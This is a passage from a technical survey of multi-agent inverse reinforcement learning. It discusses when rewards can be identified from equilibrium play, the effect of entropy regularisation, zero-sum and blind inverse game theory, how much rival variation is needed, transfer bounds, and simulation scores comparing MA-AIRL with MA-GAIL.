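Here a is the joint action, the sum runs over next states s′, and Vᵢ can be any function of the state. The terms with Vᵢ are potential shaping, with Φ = −Vᵢ. The new ambiguity is in Aᵢ, the amount by which a joint action is worse for agent i than the observed one. Aᵢ must be 0 if everyone takes the observed action and at least 0 if only agent i departs from it. If anyone else departs, Aᵢ can be any number, which follows from Freihaut and Ramponi's definition. Their printed formula sets Aᵢ to 0 in that case, but this must be a slip, because it would exclude the rewards in their own example below.

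With n agents and k actions each, kⁿ − k of the kⁿ values of Aᵢ in each state can be chosen freely. That is half of them for two drivers with two actions each, and 1,020 of 1,024 for five agents with four actions each.

In their example, an observer of the Stag Hunt sees both hunters go for stag. The feasible rewards are those under which neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone. The table sets the payoffs from the earlier Stag Hunt example beside two sets of feasible rewards that Freihaut and Ramponi give:

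| Player 1, player 2 | True rewards | Feasible rewards A | Feasible rewards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Under rewards A, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare disappears and the hunters no longer need to trust each other. Rewards B look more like Chicken. Both hunting hare is now very bad for both hunters, and there are two new equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hunts hare.

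The new equilibria under B depend on an exact tie, since a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 2 either way. An algorithm that required a strict preference for the observed actions would rule out B, but it would not solve the general problem. In a two-player game, the observations do not constrain the payoffs when both players depart from their observed actions. A feasible reward can therefore make any such combination of actions a strict equilibrium, whether or not it is one in the true game.

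### Why this is worse than with one agent

Single-agent IRL also has a large feasible set, which includes the zero reward. But all optimal policies of a Markov decision process have the same value. If the demonstrated policy is the only optimal one under the inferred reward, an agent that optimises this reward in the same environment will recover the demonstrated policy.

This guarantee does not hold in games, because different equilibria of the same game can have different values. Agents that optimise the inferred rewards can settle on an equilibrium that nobody demonstrated, even if the environment has not changed.

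Freihaut and Ramponi show how much reward players can lose as a result. In their game, two players each choose once between two actions. If their actions match, each player gets 2 or 3 immediately and 1 at every later step; otherwise, they never get any reward. The observer sees one of the two matching equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi give feasible rewards under which both kinds of mismatch are also equilibria. Players who learn to mismatch lose reward at every step, so their regret in the true game is of order 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, their regret is 11 or 12, and the most any player can get is 12.

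The theorem is stated for any algorithm that picks a non-constant feasible reward, but its proof uses one particular reward and assumes that the learners reach each of that reward's three equilibria equally often. The proof therefore shows that the feasible set contains very bad rewards, but not that a sensible algorithm would choose one.

Freihaut and Ramponi suggest that future algorithms look for rewards under which the observed equilibrium is the only one. Such rewards would help agents reproduce the demonstrations, but the rewards IESAR learned in Chicken already have this property and still imply the wrong response to a new driver.

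Freihaut and Ramponi also define a smaller feasible set, containing only rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the true game. In Chicken this would fix the error, because the equilibrium in which player 2 swerves shows that player 1 then does better by going straight. But an observer would have to find groups of drivers who had settled on each convention. Freihaut and Ramponi also point out that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

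The third equilibrium of Chicken, in which the drivers randomise, is even more informative because it reveals the relative sizes of the gain and loss from going straight, whereas the equilibria without randomness reveal only which action is better. A driver randomises only if both actions are equally good on average. Since the other driver goes straight 10% of the time, the loss from going straight into an oncoming car must be nine times the gain from going straight when the other driver swerves.

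### Noisy players as a remedy

Freihaut and Ramponi therefore turn to *entropy-regularised* games, in which each agent maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness:

Vᵢ(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ (Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) − τ log πᵢ(aᵢ,ₜ | sₜ)) ]

The temperature τ is the strength of the regularisation and corresponds to 1/λ in the earlier formula for quantal response equilibrium. An equilibrium of the regularised game is a quantal response equilibrium, so the agents sometimes take every action and their choice frequencies carry information about the size of the payoffs. If player 1 has policy μ and player 2 has policy ν, then

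Σ ν(b | s) R₁(s, a, b) = τ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ Σ ν(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)

where the sums run over player 2's actions b and the next states s′. In a one-shot game this simplifies. The difference in average payoff between two actions is τ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Freihaut and Ramponi repeated the inference 10,000 times in their matching game. Rewards inferred from noisy play created no new pure-strategy equilibria, and they correlated more closely with the true rewards than those inferred from a Nash equilibrium.

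But the left-hand side of the equation is still an average over what player 2 does, so, as with MAMQL, many different payoffs fit it. Take Chicken with τ = 1. It has an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight about 22% of the time, and there player 1's behaviour implies that

0.78 × (gain from going straight if player 2 swerves) − 0.22 × (loss from going straight if player 2 does too) ≈ −1.24

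The true gain of 1 and loss of 9 satisfy this, but so do a gain of −1 and a loss of about 2.1, which describe a driver who prefers to swerve even when the other car swerves. With a new partner who always swerves, this inferred driver makes the same mistake as the one IESAR learned. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that in general only the averaged reward can be identified, unless the observer knows more about the form of the reward or sees the agent play other opponents.

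Rare actions also make payoffs harder to infer. The error in an inferred payoff can grow as the opponent's action becomes less likely, and the number of samples required for the guarantee rises steeply with the inverse of the smallest action probability. Weak regularisation makes some actions very rare, while strong regularisation makes play mostly random.

### How much noise makes the equilibrium unique

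Regularised games are appealing partly because, according to Freihaut and Ramponi, they "yield a unique equilibrium while preserving strategic incentives". Their paper puts no condition on τ and, for uniqueness, cites work by Leonardos and colleagues on competitive games. When players' interests partly coincide, the claim fails for small τ.

Suppose two players choose between two options, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. When τ is at least 1/2, there is one equilibrium, in which each player chooses each option half the time. When τ is below 1/2, there are three equilibria. At τ = 1/4, for example, each player chooses the first option about 98% of the time in one equilibrium, 2% in another and 50% in the third.

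Chicken behaves in the same way. In one equilibrium at τ = 1, each driver goes straight 22% of the time. In another, player 1 goes straight 0.2% of the time and player 2 does so 73% of the time, and a third has the roles reversed. The equilibrium becomes unique only when τ reaches about 2.04. From there on, each driver goes straight at least 29% of the time, so they crash in at least 8% of encounters. The convention that Fu and colleagues started from, with one driver reliably giving way, cannot exist with this much noise, so it is hard to see how strategic incentives are preserved.

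A one-shot game with two players has only one equilibrium if τ is greater than D/4, where D is the most that one player's choice can change the advantage of one of the other player's actions over another. When the opponent's action probabilities shift, a player's own probabilities shift by at most D/(4τ) times as much. This factor is below 1 when τ is greater than D/4, so the players' responses to each other would shrink any difference between two candidate equilibria.

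In the matching game, D is 2, and the condition gives the exact threshold for τ, 1/2. In Chicken, going straight gives a payoff 1 higher than swerving if the other driver swerves and 9 lower if the other driver goes straight, so D is 10 and the condition requires τ above 2.5, which is somewhat stricter than necessary. In both games, the noise has to be large compared with the strategic effects the observer wants to learn about. In a Markov game, the comparison involves whole returns rather than single payoffs, so the required noise can be higher.

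Inferring rewards doesn't require a unique equilibrium. The equation for the averaged reward holds at every quantal response equilibrium, as long as all the recordings come from the same one. If an analyst pools data on drivers from two towns with opposite conventions, the combined frequencies generally fit no equilibrium of the game, and the inferred payoffs will be wrong. Uniqueness matters more for prediction, because the analyst has to say which equilibrium the players will reach after the game changes.

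### What two-player zero-sum games allow

If two players' rewards always add up to zero, the regularised equilibrium is unique for every τ above zero. One player maximises and the other minimises the same quantity:

max over μ, min over ν of Σ Σ μ(a) ν(b) Q(a, b) + τH(μ) − τH(ν)

Q(a, b) is player 1's payoff, and H is entropy. The entropy terms make this strictly concave in μ and strictly convex in ν, so it has a single saddle point. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, show that one such equilibrium can be enough to determine the whole payoff table. They assume that Q(a, b) = φ(a, b) · θ, where the analyst knows the d features φ and has to find the d weights θ. If player 1 has m actions and player 2 has n, the equilibrium conditions become linear equations:

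Σ ν(b) [Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)] = τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)) for a = 2, …, m

Σ μ(a) [Q(a, b) − Q(a, 1)] = −τ log(ν(b)/ν(1)) for b = 2, …, n

The first sum runs over player 2's actions and the second over player 1's. There are m + n − 2 equations, and Liao and colleagues prove that θ is unique if and only if d of them are independent. This is their *rank condition*.

A penalty kick makes a small example. The striker shoots left or right and the keeper dives left or right. The striker gets θ₁ if the keeper dives the wrong way, plus θ₂ for shooting right, which is her stronger side. With θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, she shoots right 62.5% of the time and he dives right 62.2% of the time. An observer who knows the features and τ can work backwards from these frequencies:

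- The keeper's choices give θ₁ × 0.25 = 0.5 × log(0.622/0.378), so θ₁ = 1.
- The striker's choices give θ₂ − θ₁ × 0.244 = 0.5 × log(0.625/0.375), so θ₂ = 0.5.

These payoffs still apply against a new opponent. Against a keeper who always dives right, the striker gets 1 for shooting left and 0.5 for shooting right, so she should shoot left. In Chicken, the observer could not work out a player's best action against a new opponent.

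The assumption of opposed interests is essential here. The observer can infer θ₁, a fact about the striker's payoffs, from the keeper's dives only because the keeper loses whatever the striker gains. Without this assumption, the observer would have only the striker's equation for two unknowns. The features are just as important as the assumption. If each player has 10 actions, the payoff table has 100 entries but the equilibrium gives only 18 equations, so the analyst must know in advance how to build all 100 payoffs from at most 18 features.

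Many interactions don't fit these assumptions. One of Liao and colleagues' motivating applications is pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Both sellers gain from the higher prices, so a zero-sum model cannot represent their interaction.

The rank condition also depends on how the players behave. If the striker has no stronger side, θ₂ is 0 and both players choose at random regardless of θ₁, so the observer can't tell whether a goal is worth a lot or nothing. For such cases, Liao and colleagues construct a set that, with high probability, contains all the feasible weights up to a size limit. They prove that its distance from the true feasible set shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. They also discuss choosing the smallest feasible weights, which in the penalty example would be zero, meaning that neither player cares about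 goals.

For Markov games, the same conditions apply to the long-run value Qₕ(s, a, b) at each time step h, with the equations from all states combined. Subtracting the expected value of the next state then gives the reward. The reward at a step is unique if the rank condition holds at that step and all later ones.

A feature that depends only on the state adds the same amount to every action, so it drops out of the equations and its weight remains unknown. The rank condition can therefore hold only if no combination of the features depends on the state alone. The method removes the ambiguity from potential shaping through this restriction on the features.

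Liao and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are linear in the same features. Since probabilities add up to one, some combination of the features must then equal 1 everywhere, and the theorem's rank condition can never hold. Their results on sets of feasible rewards don't depend on this condition, but the uniqueness result for Markov games needs a weaker assumption about the dynamics.

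### When the players' noise is unknown

The penalty-kick calculation used the value of τ, which an observer would rarely know. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) treats τ as another unknown. Separating θ from τ is difficult because behaviour depends only on their ratio, θ/τ. A striker with payoffs of 10 and 5 and a temperature of 5 would behave exactly like the one above, so careful play for low stakes can look the same as careless play for high stakes.

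To separate θ from τ, Virk and colleagues assume that the weight vector has known length ‖θ‖ = C. They prove that θ and τ are then unique exactly when the rank condition holds and the players don't choose uniformly at random. Their method estimates the action frequencies, finds θ/τ by least squares, and rescales the result to length C, which also gives τ. They extend the method to Markov games by assuming only that Q is linear in the features, which avoids the conflict over transition probabilities.

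So the method infers how rational the players are only relative to an assumed size of the stakes. If C is set to twice its true value, the estimated temperature doubles. The direction of θ, meaning the relative importance of the features, doesn't depend on C. In simulations by Virk and colleagues, the error in the direction stayed low for values of C from a tenth to ten times the true value.

They also compared their method with the one by Liao and colleagues in random games with 10 actions per player, 5 features, 10,000 observations and a true temperature of 2:

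| Method | Assumed temperature | Average error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | none (estimated) | 0.124 |
| Liao and colleagues | 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Liao and colleagues | 1 | 0.503 |
| Liao and colleagues | 4 | 1.045 |

The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the method was given the length of the true weights, which was 1. Halving the assumed temperature halves the inferred weights, which by itself produces an error of about 0.5, and doubling it produces an error of about 1. All four rows use the same least-squares step, so their weights differ in scale but imply the same relative importance of the features.

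The scale often doesn't matter for transfer. An analyst needs only θ/τ to predict the same players in a new zero-sum game with the same features, provided the players are as noisy as before. The analyst needs to separate θ from τ if the players' noise changes, for instance with experience, or if the new game adds payoffs of a known size, such as a cash prize.

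## Proofs about how much variation identifies a reward

From a single equilibrium, an observer can usually learn an agent's payoffs only as averages over what the other agents do. Observing the agent with different partners or rivals gives different averages, and with enough of these the observer can solve for the individual payoffs. Recent proofs show how many partners or rivals are needed, and that the rivals' behaviour must differ a lot for the recovered payoffs to be of much practical use.

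### Averages that hide a payoff

A food vendor can spend each day at a festival, earning 3, or in a town square, earning 4 if a rival stays away and 0 if the rival turns up. If the rival stays away on half of all days, the square is worth 2 on average, so the vendor should choose the festival. An observer who assumes that the square always pays 2 will predict the vendor's choices correctly as long as the rival's behavior doesn't change. But if the rival starts staying away on 90% of days, the square is worth 3.6 on average, and the vendor should move there. A vendor following the inferred reward would stay at the festival, because under that reward the square is still worth 2.

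If the van's choices are noisy, and the observer knows how noisy and what the festival pays, the choice frequencies reveal the square's average value in both periods. That gives two equations for x, the payoff with the rival away, and y, the payoff with the rival there:

0.5x + 0.5y = 2

0.9x + 0.1y = 3.6

The only solution is x = 4 and y = 0, and these payoffs give the right choice against any rival.

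Fu and colleagues had this goal in mind when they proposed player-agnostic rationality. They describe the standard as unaffected by changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone, but because it compares best achievable values, a large added constant is enough to fail it. A version that tests behaviour would require, for all π₋ᵢ,

max over πᵢ of Rᵢ*(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ*(π̂ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ ε

Here Rᵢ* is the true reward and π̂ᵢ is the agent's best policy against π₋ᵢ under the inferred reward. An inferred reward that differs from the true one only by an added constant passes this test, while one that swaps the payoffs of two actions correctly fails.

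Fu and colleagues see two ways to get such a reward. The observer can collect data in which the same agent, with the same reward, meets different players, as with the van. Or the observer can narrow the reward class until each equilibrium fits only one reward in it, which they tested in auctions. Liao and colleagues similarly narrow the class by assuming opposed interests and known features.

Narrowing the class of possible rewards is much easier than finding new rivals, but the single answer it guarantees may be wrong. For example, if an observer allows only constant payoffs for the square, a payoff of 2 is the only one that fits the first period.

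### Rival policies and dynamics remove different ambiguities

In a game with several steps, the van's two equations are no longer enough, because the agent also cares about where its actions lead. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out what an observer needs instead. They consider one player who faces rivals in a Markov game and assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the noise in the player's choices. The player's payoffs must be the same in all the data, and only the rivals' policies and the game's dynamics may vary.

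Observing the player under new dynamics resolves the ambiguity from potential shaping. Shaping terms that use the game's own dynamics leave the player's choices unchanged whatever the rivals do, so observing more rivals under the same dynamics can't reveal them. If payoffs may depend on the rivals' actions in any way, one number per state stays undetermined. Under a second set of dynamics, the same shaping terms generally do affect choices, as in the example of the robot with crossed wires, and only an added constant leaves choices unchanged under both.

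Observing behavior under new rival policies can resolve the ambiguity caused by averaging over the rival's actions, and no change of dynamics can replace this. Suppose the van now works in two towns and decides each day whether to drive to the other one. Suppose also that its true payoffs in town 1 rise by 2 when the rival stays away and fall by 2 when it turns up, whatever the van does that day. In town 2, they rise or fall by 0.5 under the same conditions. The table shows the average effect of this change under three rival policies.

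| Rival policy | Rival away in town 1 | Rival away in town 2 | Average change in town 1 | Average change in town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 90% | 50% | 1.6 | 0 |

Against policies A and B, the change is worth the same in both towns, so it doesn't affect which town the van favours. Even better roads or a faster engine wouldn't help the observer. Against policy C, town 1 is worth 1.6 more per day, so a van with the altered payoffs would start to favour it.

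The number of rival policies needed follows from counting such hidden changes. Let M be the number of states, and let K be the number of independent features that describe how the payoff depends on the rivals' actions. A hidden change then has K numbers to choose in each state, or MK in total. To stay hidden under one rival policy, its average must be the same in all M states, which is M − 1 equations. With E rival policies there are at most E(M − 1) equations, and an added constant satisfies them all. Leaving nothing but the constant therefore requires

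E ≥ ⌈(MK − 1) / (M − 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Liu and Lin prove that this many well-chosen policies, combined with two sets of dynamics, are also sufficient.

The van example has two states, and the van's payoff can differ between "rival away" and "rival there", so M = 2, K = 2 and E = 3. Since the van has two actions, its payoff consists of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers. Three rival policies give six equations under one set of dynamics and twelve under two. Seven of those twelve are independent, and they determine the payoff except for the constant.

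K almost entirely determines how fast the requirement grows with the number of rivals. The next table applies the formula to a game with ten states in which each rival has two actions, such as entering a market or staying out.

| How the payoff depends on the rivals | K, 3 rivals | Policies, 3 rivals | K, 10 rivals | Policies, 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In proportion to the number active | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
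| A separate effect for each rival, added up | 4 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| The same, plus an effect for each pair | 7 | 8 | 56 | 63 |
| In any way | 8 | 9 | 1,024 | 1,138 |

Few observers will see ten rivals behave in 1,138 different ways, so all but the smallest games require some restriction on payoffs. Thirteen policies are enough for a model in which the rivals' effects add up, but far too few to estimate all the interactions that such a model leaves out. The observer therefore has to assume much of the restriction without being able to test it.

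The formula gives a minimum, and some common models need more. In economic models of market entry, for example, the state often records which firms were active in the previous period. Suppose payoffs are unrestricted and the state consists of last period's actions and one of three levels of demand. Liu and Lin prove that two sets of dynamics then leave at least three numbers undetermined, only one of which is accounted for by the constant, however many rival policies the observer adds.

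An observer who identifies a player's reward up to a constant can work out the player's best response to any new rivals and dynamics, once these are specified. Such a reward passes the behavioural version of player-agnostic rationality but can fail the original formula. It isn't enough to predict a new equilibrium, which also depends on the rivals' payoffs. It also doesn't show how well off the player is, because the unknown constant changes the player's total return.

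### When new partners also bring new dynamics

Restricting payoffs can remove the need for a second set of dynamics. Potential shaping adds a term that depends on the next state, which usually depends on the rivals' actions. If the reward class doesn't allow payoffs to depend on those actions in that way, it excludes the shaped reward. Liu and Lin prove that for almost all dynamics, any restriction with K smaller than the number of combinations of rival actions rules out every shaping change except adding a constant.

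The observer then needs more rival policies, because each one supplies fewer equations. For example, with ten states, three rivals whose effects are additive, and a player with two actions, the observer needs five rival policies if there are two sets of dynamics. With a single set, the observer needs eight or nine, and Liu and Lin's bounds don't determine which.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use such a restriction to learn from agents who regroup. In their model, each agent i has an intrinsic reward rᵢ that depends only on the state and its own action, and a level of altruism λᵢ. In a group of n agents, it acts on

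Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + λᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ rₖ(s, aₖ)

where the sum runs over the other members k. A selfish agent has λᵢ = 0, and one with a negative λᵢ gains from others' losses.

The distinction between rᵢ and λᵢ matters for transfer. Suppose an altruistic robot fetches parcels for a partner who likes parcels. An observer who infers only the combined reward Rᵢ will conclude that the robot likes parcels too, and expect it to keep fetching them for a partner who dislikes them. An observer who infers rᵢ and λᵢ separately can substitute the new partner's rewards and predict that the robot will stop.

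Partners affect a selfish agent in this model only through the next state, so changing its partners is equivalent to changing the dynamics. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing the agent in two groups determines its reward up to a constant if the groups' induced dynamics satisfy a rank condition. The condition requires that every shaping change, except adding a constant, alter the agent's behavior in at least one group. Liu and Lin's count for K = 1 and a single set of dynamics is also two.

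To identify an altruistic agent's reward, the observer must also determine the other agents' rewards, so every agent must appear in two suitably different groups. Three agents can be enough in a two-player game, since they can form three pairs and each agent appears in two of them. The proofs assume that λᵢ is known, though Villin and Dimitrakakis state that not knowing it adds no further ambiguity under the same conditions.

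Because rᵢ ignores the other agents' current actions, the model can't directly describe a van that earns less when a rival turns up. Villin and Dimitrakakis reply that the joint state can include any such interaction. That works if the state records who was where, but the rank condition must then hold in the larger game, which isn't guaranteed. They also state that quantal response equilibria are unique. This is false for Chicken at low noise, but their identification argument needs only one equilibrium per group of recordings.

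### Why small differences between rivals are not enough

Liu and Lin prove that the rival policies can be almost identical and still meet the minimum count. With unlimited data, the observer could solve the equations using probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, but with real data, sampling error would obscure such small differences.

The problem is much worse for payoffs that depend on several rivals jointly. Suppose three rivals each choose between actions X and Y, independently and with equal probability. In a second data set, each chooses X with probability 0.5 + η/2, so η = 0.1 means 55% instead of 50%. Now compare three possible components of the player's payoff:

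- one rival's action: +1 if that rival chooses X, −1 if it chooses Y
- an interaction of two rivals: +1 if they choose the same action, −1 if they differ
- an interaction of all three: +1 if an odd number choose X, −1 otherwise

All of them average zero in the first data set. In the second, the averages are η, η² and η³.

| Rivals involved, d | Average at η = 0.1 | Average at η = 0.05 | Extra data needed when η halves |
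|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4 times |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 16 times |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.000125 | 64 times |

The last column follows from sampling error shrinking with the square root of the sample size, so the observer needs 16 times the data to detect an effect a quarter as large. In general, keeping the same precision when the spread falls from η to η′ takes (η/η′)^(2d) times as much data.

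Liu and Lin's theorem extends this to Markov games. Let d be the largest number of rivals whose actions interact in the payoff, and suppose every observed rival policy is within η of a common baseline. Then either the data fail to determine the payoffs, or the least visible change to the payoffs alters the observable quantities by at most κη^d per unit of change. The number κ doesn't depend on how many policies or sets of dynamics the observer has, so adding more of either can't improve the rate.

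The proof considers a payoff change that is the same for all the player's own actions, like the one in the two towns. Such a change affects choices only through the states that the player expects to reach. Its average under any of the rival policies is small, of order η^d. However much the dynamics differ, they can multiply that average by at most 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 for γ = 0.9.

The theorem also requires rivals to randomise independently given the state. If two rivals shared a signal, each could still choose X half the time while their choices matched 55% of the time. The two-rival interaction would then average 0.1 instead of 0.01. Liu and Lin's equilibrium rules this out because each rival's noise is private, but real competitors may well react to common news that the analyst doesn't record. The interaction might then be easier to measure than the theorem suggests, though the analyst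 would need a different model to use this.

In simulations with one rival and 2,000 markets, Liu and Lin varied η and computed 95% confidence intervals for two payoff differences, only one of which depended on the rival. The interval for that one was 8.77 wide at η = 0.02 and 0.30 wide at η = 0.4, while the other stayed about 0.11 wide. With two rivals and η = 0.093, the interval for the rivals' interaction was 3,756 times as wide as the one for a payoff that ignores rivals. They found the same weakness in records of which routes airlines chose to fly.

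Conventional confidence intervals can hide the problem because they treat the estimated rival policies and dynamics as exact. In the two-rival simulations with 500 markets, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 78% of the time. Liu and Lin propose a test-based interval that accounts for errors in the estimated policies and dynamics. It remains valid however weak the data are, and becomes very wide when they contain little information.

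An experimenter might try to create the missing variation by paying rivals to change their behaviour. Liu and Lin show that suitable payments can produce any small shift in the rivals' policies around a well-behaved equilibrium. This guarantee covers only small shifts, which are the least informative. Using differences between markets instead is difficult because the method requires payoffs to be the same in each market. If one region has more discount airlines than another, average rival behaviour will differ between them, but the payoffs probably will too.

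### Transfer to new dynamics with one agent

For a selfish agent in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, new partners with fixed policies are equivalent to new environment dynamics, so theorems about one agent in changing environments apply directly. When payoffs depend on what the others do, these theorems address only part of the problem, but they show how much performance an agent can lose by optimizing an approximately correct reward.

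*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) calls a reward *ε-transferable* to a set of dynamics if an agent that optimises it in any of those dynamics loses at most ε under the true reward. The agents are noisy, so the returns include a bonus for randomness. Earlier theorems showed that two demonstrators with the same reward and different dynamics are enough for perfect transfer, provided the dynamics pass the rank test above. But they assumed that the observer knows the demonstrators' policies exactly.

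They give a counterexample that shows what can go wrong otherwise. It corresponds to the example of the robot with two rooms, where each step that begins in the right-hand room earns 1 and γ = 0.9. Under the first dynamics, the robot lands in the left-hand room 75% of the time whatever it does. Under the second, it lands in the right-hand room 75% of the time, except that one command in the left-hand room is slightly more likely to keep it there. The robot has almost no influence on where it goes, so it acts almost at random. As a result, a reward of −1 for the right-hand room, the negative of the true reward, explains the demonstrations nearly as well as the true reward does, even though the two dynamics pass the rank test.

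Now give the robot real control. In the new environment, it can leave the left-hand room whenever it likes, and once in the right-hand room it stays there for good. With the reversed reward, it chooses to remain in the left-hand room on about 96% of the steps that begin there, compared with 21% under the true reward. Averaged over the two starting rooms, this costs it 4.81 in return. (The formula that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour print for the new dynamics names the wrong room, but their figure of 4.81 fits the version described here.)

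They replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. Each set of dynamics leaves the observer with a flat region of rewards that fit equally well, which one can picture as a line once added constants are set aside. Two lines that cross at a wide angle pin down a point. If they are almost parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. With θ for this angle, the bound on the loss under any new dynamics is

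ε = ε̂ / [c · sin²(θ/2)]

Here ε̂ is how far the demonstrators are from optimal under the inferred reward, and c depends on the noise and the size of the problem. For small angles, halving θ quadruples the bound. The bound in Liu and Lin's theorem also quadruples when η halves and only one rival matters.

The constant c can be extremely small. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound on the loss contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest possible reward and τ is the temperature. For R = 1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million, so the theorem gives no useful bound for realistic amounts of data. Still, how well rewards transfer does seem to depend on the angle. In a simulated grid, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour inferred rewards from one demonstrator in a north wind and another in an east wind. When these winds were stronger, the two dynamics differed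 more and the inferred rewards worked better in a south wind.

With a single demonstrator, the proof guarantees transfer only to similar dynamics. Part of the error bound shrinks as the data improve. The rest depends on how much the new dynamics differ from the old, and more observation does not reduce it.

Someone who can choose the environments should therefore pick ones that reveal what is still unknown about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for doing this when the possible dynamics come from a fixed list. The algorithm first collects demonstrations under each set of dynamics and fits a reward. It then estimates how much a new demonstration under each set would reveal about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain, requests one where that amount is largest, refits the reward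 and repeats.

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert's noise level is known, the worst loss across the listed dynamics falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the length of the list, although a longer list needs a longer warm-up. Dynamics outside the list have an extra error that more demonstrations can't reduce, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the listed dynamics reveal.

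In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn was after 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

Villin and colleagues also tested rewards on 1,000 new sets of dynamics, after 100 demonstrations in random environments with 20 states. The table gives the largest loss of return for training lists in which all the dynamics were about equally different from each other, and for lists in which some were close together and some far apart.

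| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Each set of dynamics in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward inferred from one set of dynamics | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Policy copied from one set of dynamics | 0.151 | 0.200 |

On the first list, most of the gain came from varying the dynamics at all, and choosing them cleverly added little. The choice mattered much more on the second list. The last two rows count against the usual argument for inferring rewards. With demonstrations from only one set of dynamics, the inferred reward did worse in new environments than a copy of the policy, probably because an agent optimises everything in an inferred reward, including the parts the demonstrations left undetermined.

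## Simulations that compare inferred rewards with known ones

Simulations show how close an algorithm comes to the true reward with a limited set of recordings, whereas the proofs describe what unlimited data could reveal. Researchers choose a reward, train agents on it until they play well, and record them. They give the inference algorithm only the recordings, then compare the reward it infers with the one they chose. They couldn't make this comparison with real drivers or animals, whose true rewards are unknown.

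### What the scores measure

The most direct score is the correlation between the true reward R and the inferred reward R̂ over a sample of steps. Pearson's coefficient is

cov(R, R̂) / (σ_R · σ_R̂)

where cov is the covariance and σ a standard deviation. It is 1 if the two rewards rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient does the same for the rankings of the steps. As *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, Pearson's coefficient ignores differences in scale and added constants, which IRL can't identify anyway.

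Potential shaping can change the correlation, however. The parcel robot's original and shaped rewards lead to the same behaviour, but their correlation over the four combinations of room and command is exactly 0.

A high correlation can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose a car gets a reward of 2 for arriving and −4 for a collision, and that 1,000 recorded steps include 200 arrivals and 2 collisions. An inferred reward that gets every arrival right but gives collisions a reward of 0 has a correlation of 0.98 with the true one. Good drivers rarely crash, so crashes have little effect on a correlation calculated from their recordings. *IR³* (2026), which infers the rewards behind the training of language models, adds a score for a similar problem with high rewards, measuring how far the inferred and true rewards agree on which responses belong in the top 10%.

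Many studies instead report the true return of the learned policies. This measures how well the agents behave, but a policy that copies demonstrations without inferring a reward can also score highly. MA-AIRL, MAMQL and MA-UITD learn policies and rewards in the same training run, so a high return does not show that a new agent could learn the behaviour from the finished reward.

Another score, regret under the true reward, can be low even at an equilibrium that nobody demonstrated. Researchers also have to estimate regret by training a better policy, and if that training goes badly, the estimate is too low.

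### MA-AIRL against MA-GAIL

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL in three small games in 2019. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to reach three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In keep-away, an agent heads for a target while an adversary tries to infer where the agent is going and block it. Trained experts supplied 200 episodes of 50 steps for each game. The table gives the correlations between the inferred and true rewards.

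| Game | Pearson, MA-GAIL | Pearson, MA-AIRL | Spearman, MA-GAIL | Spearman, MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away, agent | 0.497 | 0.720 | 0.424 | 0.534 |
| Keep-away, adversary | 0.392 | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.907 |

MA-AIRL did better in every row, and in the cooperative games it gave the agents similar rewards without prior information that they shared a goal. Keep-away was harder. A Pearson correlation of about 0.7 means a straight-line fit accounts for only about half of the variation in the true reward.

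MA-GAIL is a weak baseline for this comparison because its discriminator's output approaches a constant as imitation improves. In the navigation task, the correlation between its inferred rewards and the known ones started high and fell sharply during training, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. The size of the gap between the two methods therefore depends partly on when training stops.

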